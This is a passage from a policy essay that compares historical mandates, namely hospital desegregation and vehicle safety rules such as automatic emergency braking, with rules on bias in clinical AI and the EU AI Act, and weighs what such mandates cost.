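Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees (2020) dispute the result. They used certification dates across five Deep South states and found no effect on the gap between Black and white infant deaths. They think many hospitals made only cosmetic changes to satisfy inspectors.

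Both studies could be partly right. If certification was often a formality, its date is a poor guide to when a hospital actually began treating Black babies, and a study based on those dates would miss benefits that came later. But the newer study covers more states, so the 5,000 to 7,000 figure is less secure than its fame suggests. The money certainly got hospitals to sign up quickly, but researchers still dispute whether it got them to care for patients equally.

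### Automatic braking

Of any country's AI-related laws in this field, the US rule on automatic emergency braking is the most similar to the old car rules. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the requirements. New cars and light trucks must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and start braking for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. NHTSA issued the rule in 2024 and presented it as making the feature "standard, rather than a luxury".

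NHTSA expects the rule to prevent 362 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Carmakers would spend about $354 million a year, or $23 per vehicle. That is just under $1 million per death prevented, not counting the injuries prevented.

The legal deadline for automatic emergency braking is still September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying it to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The public has 60 days to comment before the agency decides. Early tests of 2025 models suggested that current systems often fail at high speed or in poor light.

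The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, had already sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, although its announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), calls automatic braking "a game-changing safety technology". The case has been on hold since February 2025.

Opponents of the delay point out that some form of automatic braking is already in 90% of new cars (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, 2026). Like the stability control rule, the braking rule would finish spreading a technology that most new cars already have, but it also requires better performance than most cars now achieve. That improvement matters most for pedestrians. Jessica Cicchino (2022) found that braking systems with pedestrian detection cut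 pedestrian crashes by about 27%, but found no evidence that they helped on unlit roads at night. About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

By NHTSA's original figures, two model years of cars without the better systems would mean about 720 more deaths (2 × 362) over those cars' lifetimes. The delay would cause fewer deaths than that if carmakers improve their systems anyway, or if they couldn't have met the standard by 2029.

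Poorer drivers would wait longest under either deadline. If households keep replacing cars at the pace described earlier, those earning $15,000 to $24,999 would get a compliant car in early 2042 on average under the present deadline, and in early 2044 under the new one. Richer households would get theirs nearly four years sooner. Pedestrians in poor neighbourhoods would also wait longer for this protection, because more of the cars there are old.

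The airbag deaths show why it matters whom safety tests represent. The braking tests use both child and adult dummies, an improvement on 1991. Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors from academic research and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. These detectors aren't the ones in cars on sale, but the result shows why testing with only one kind of pedestrian would be a mistake.

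### Discrimination by clinical algorithms

The federal ban on discrimination through clinical algorithms follows the hospital rules of the 1960s in attaching a condition to federal money. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* reports that the ban covers tools for screening, diagnosis, treatment planning and resource allocation, and the algorithms insurers use to approve treatments in advance.

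The rule bans using these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It also requires "reasonable efforts" to find out which tools take any of those traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk that they cause discrimination.

The second part would not cover the software that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, because that software did not use race. The general ban might still apply, but Luan and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the ban covers such tools.

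The rule remains in force, although a court has struck down other parts of the same 2024 regulation, on gender identity (Federal Register, 2026). Enforcement is the weaker point, given the presidential order mentioned earlier. Unnikrishnan and colleagues noted in 2025 that no US regulator had yet imposed a fine for algorithmic bias.

In July 2026 the health department, HHS, also narrowed its Title VI regulations by removing liability for unequal effects, so they now cover only intentional discrimination. Officials can still treat a statistical gap as one piece of evidence of intent. The change is limited to Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), so it doesn't repeal the rule on algorithms. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling had already barred patients from suing over unequal effects under Title VI, leaving enforcement to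 the government.

Hospitals that segregated their wards in 1965 did so deliberately, and inspectors could see it. A hospital that buys biased software may not intend the bias or know about it, so a law about intent is a poor fit. The incentive also differs, because Medicare offered hospitals new money in 1966, whereas hospitals today would have to believe that the government might take existing money away.

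### Duties to test, and duties to supply

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring accuracy across groups. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must use suitably representative data and, where appropriate, tell buyers how well the system works for particular groups. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also found that, for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the Act is lacking on both the fair sharing of benefits and the fairness of decisions.

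The American ban and the European Act govern tools that someone has chosen to sell or use. A rural hospital that uses no AI complies, and so does a company that never builds a tool for a language with few speakers. The automatic braking rule is the only one here that requires anyone to supply protection.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026. Luan and colleagues cite research showing that many entered the market with little or no published clinical evaluation. A duty to publish accuracy by group would therefore require information that often hasn't been published even for patients as a whole.

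### What mandates can cost

Carmakers argue that the braking rule will make cars more expensive. NHTSA estimates an increase of $23 per car, which is less than 0.05% of the average new-car price of about $50,000. Even if the increase were ten times larger, few people would put off buying a car because of it. The estimate may well be too low, because NHTSA assumed that better software would provide much of the required improvement, and its 2026 tests suggest that some cars will need more than software changes.

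Price is a bigger concern for AI tools with few users. Thorough testing adds to a tool's fixed costs, which a tool with few users must spread over fewer sales, so a rule that matters little for a chest X-ray product could make a tool for a rare disease unviable.

Regulations can also keep a design from changing. Carmakers couldn't fit gentler airbags until the government changed the test. In June 2026 the transport department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, decades after regulators wrote it with a human driver in mind (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). Earlier that year NHTSA asked for examples of "vestigial" standards and received nearly forty comments, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington.

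The braking rule avoids some of this because it requires a result, such as stopping before a pedestrian, and lets carmakers choose the sensors. Companies still tend to design for the test, though. A rule on AI accuracy would need regular updates as patients, software and known failures change, and updates can be slow. The airbag rule took years to correct even after children had died.

Companies sometimes leave a market, although the best example involves lawsuits more than mandates. In the early 1980s American parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine. Prices rose, and for a time all but one commercial supplier stopped selling it, even though most states required it for school and demand was guaranteed. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without a trial, and the supply recovered. Carmakers didn't stop selling cars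 in the United States over airbags or stability control, presumably because the market was too valuable to lose. Patients whom an AI company can drop at little cost, such as a small group for whom accuracy is expensive, are in a weaker position than car buyers or the families who needed the vaccine.

Poor hospitals may be unable to comply with a rule. When HHS issued the ban on discriminatory algorithms, it said it would consider a provider's size and resources in judging whether the provider's efforts were reasonable. That spares small clinics from requirements they can't meet, but it also leaves the patients of the smallest providers with the weakest protection. A stricter duty could push those providers to stop using AI, much as the doctors do in Luan and colleagues' model.

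Making the seller do the main testing would be cheaper, since one careful study can serve every hospital that buys the product. Hospitals would still need to check the tool on their own patients, because accuracy varies between places, and small hospitals may find it harder to get the information they need for this. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from October, covers decision support and removes or loosens some requirements on certified health software.

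The desegregation campaign suggests paying for the local checks. Medicare could add a small sum to its payments for an AI service only when a hospital reports how the tool performed for its own patients. Critical access hospitals could include the checks in the costs they already claim from Medicare. The dispute over the Southern hospitals is a reason to check more than the paperwork, for example by having inspectors rerun a sample of cases.
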